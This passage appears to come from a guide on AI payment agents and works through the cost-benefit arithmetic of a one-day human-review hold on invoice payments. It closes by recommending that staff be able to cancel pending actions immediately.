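Holding actions back leaves more time but has its own cost. Take the agent from the first section, which pays 2,000 invoices of $1,000 a month, and suppose a one-day hold makes 1% of them miss a 2% discount for early payment. The company loses

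20 × $20 = $400 a month.

That agent also paid two invoices a month at 100 times their amount, at a cost of $99,000 each. If staff caught only one in ten of those errors during the hold, they would save an average of $19,800 a month, so the hold would be well worth its cost. With an agent that made such an error once in ten years, the hold would save an average of about $80 a month, and the company would do better to hold only wires, payments to new suppliers and unusually large amounts.

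A hold can also delay a correction, as Moonwell's mandatory waiting period did. Staff should therefore be able to cancel a pending action immediately, even if every new payment has to wait.
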